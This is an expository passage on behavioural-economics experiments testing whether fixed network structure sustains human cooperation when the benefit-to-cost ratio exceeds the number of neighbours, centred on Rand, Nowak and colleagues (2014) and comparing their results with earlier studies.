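Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, proposed another reason for the earlier failures. Weak-selection theory predicts that cooperation succeeds on a network only if b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, k, and most experiments had not met this condition. Rand and colleagues placed players on a ring with k/2 neighbours on each side. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour b points. After every round, players saw their neighbours' moves and payoffs.

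The first experiment had 109 students at Yale, who played for 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each player had two neighbours, and the benefit of cooperation was six times its cost. Players kept their positions in seven groups and changed them every round in the other six. Cooperation stayed high in the fixed groups and declined in the others, and the difference over the second half of the game was significant (P = 0.039).

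For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. They tested every combination of k = 2, 4 or 6 with b/c = 2, 4 or 6 on fixed networks, and added shuffled controls for the three combinations in which b/c exceeds k. Each of the 12 treatments had four groups of about 24 people, who played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

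On fixed networks where b/c exceeded k, cooperation fell at first and then levelled off. On the other fixed networks, it was still falling in the second half. Cooperation in the last round was also higher when b/c exceeded k than when the two were equal (P = 0.034), so the change occurred where the rule predicted it. In the shuffled controls, cooperation declined even though b/c exceeded k.

Cooperators formed clusters only on the networks where b/c exceeded k. On those networks, defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. The difference in final cooperation remained after the researchers controlled for b/c itself, although the evidence was weaker (P = 0.047).

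The evidence that cooperation levelled off is weaker than the evidence that the treatments differed, because a test that finds no significant decline over seven or eight rounds could miss a slow one. The 50-round experiment is better evidence of lasting cooperation, but it tested only one combination of benefit and number of neighbours, in small groups.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

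The earlier condition for general two-player games extends the rule to the weak prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 7, 0, 10 and 0, the condition becomes 7σ > 10. On a large regular network σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1), so k must be below 17/3, about 5.67. Rand and colleagues treat 17/3 as the game's equivalent of b/c.

Their comparison includes Rand (2011), *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation*, where cooperation decayed on both fixed and shuffled networks, and a 2007 experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel. They add that experiments by Cassar, by Suri and Watts, and by Wang, Suri and Watts also did not meet the condition.

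| Experiment | Neighbours (k) | b/c or its equivalent | Condition met? | Stable cooperation with fixed neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 4 | 3 | No | No |
| Grujić and colleagues | 8 | 5.67 | No | No |
| Rand, 2011 | 3.25 on average | 2 | No | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 10 | 5 | No | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 4 | 5 | Yes | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | No |
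| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal network | 3.13 on average | 5.67 | Uncertain | No |
| Rand and colleagues, three treatments | 2 or 4 | 4 or 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, six treatments | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | No | No |

The condition accounts for most of the results in the table, but not for those from Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' lattice. Rand and colleagues object that this experiment included only one lattice and one unequal network, so it provides two independent observations, however many students took part. They also suggest that high-school students may experiment more than older players. The first objection limits how far the result generalises, but a lattice of 625 people is still a substantial counterexample. One cannot tell from the average number of neighbours whether the unequal network met the condition.

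In Kirchkamp and Nagel's experiment, players did not know how payoffs depended on moves and had to work it out from the results. Rand and colleagues argue that this would have led the players to experiment more, which breaks up clusters. How much players experimented varied between studies. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, though this figure comes from only 45 such situations. In Rand and colleagues' online experiment, the rate was 14.1 per cent when b/c was at most k and 5.1 per cent when b/c was higher.

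In theory, random changes of strategy raise the required ratio. Rand and colleagues calculate that when the rate of such changes is 5.1 per cent, b/c must exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. Their three successful treatments satisfy this. But the low rate could be a result of successful cooperation as well as a cause of it, because people whose neighbours all cooperate have less reason to switch when cooperating brings high payoffs. Some changes may also be deliberate attempts to exploit neighbours rather than random.

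The threshold also depends on group size. For groups of 24, the exact threshold is 2.2 with two neighbours and 5.5 with four. All three successful treatments exceed these values, but the one with four neighbours and b/c = 6 does so only narrowly. It would fall below the threshold in any group of fewer than 20, and the online groups ranged from 15 to 34.

Fixed neighbours can also reward and punish each other, which the theory behind the rule leaves out. Rand and colleagues reply that earlier experiments had fixed neighbours too, and cooperation still declined. This shows that repeated play is not enough to sustain cooperation, but it does not rule out reciprocity in their own successful treatments. When a person with two neighbours stops cooperating to punish a defector, this hurts only one other neighbour, and the defector loses more when the benefit is large. Low k and high b therefore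 favour reciprocity as well as satisfying the rule.

Rand and colleagues suggest another explanation for why the rule predicts their results, which would work even if players don't copy successful neighbours. When b exceeds kc, a single cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the whole cost of cooperating, and people might continue to cooperate as long as they do no worse than they would if everyone defected. However, this does not fit the two large Spanish experiments, which used the weak prisoner's dilemma. In that game a cooperator never earns less than the zero that everyone gets from mutual defection, so cooperation should have lasted, but it declined in both experiments.

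The evidence for cooperation is more consistent in experiments where people can choose their partners. In the 2011 experiment, cooperation remained high when players could change their ties frequently. They tended to break ties with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, so players who defected could lose partners. When players could change ties only occasionally, cooperation declined, as it had on the fixed networks.
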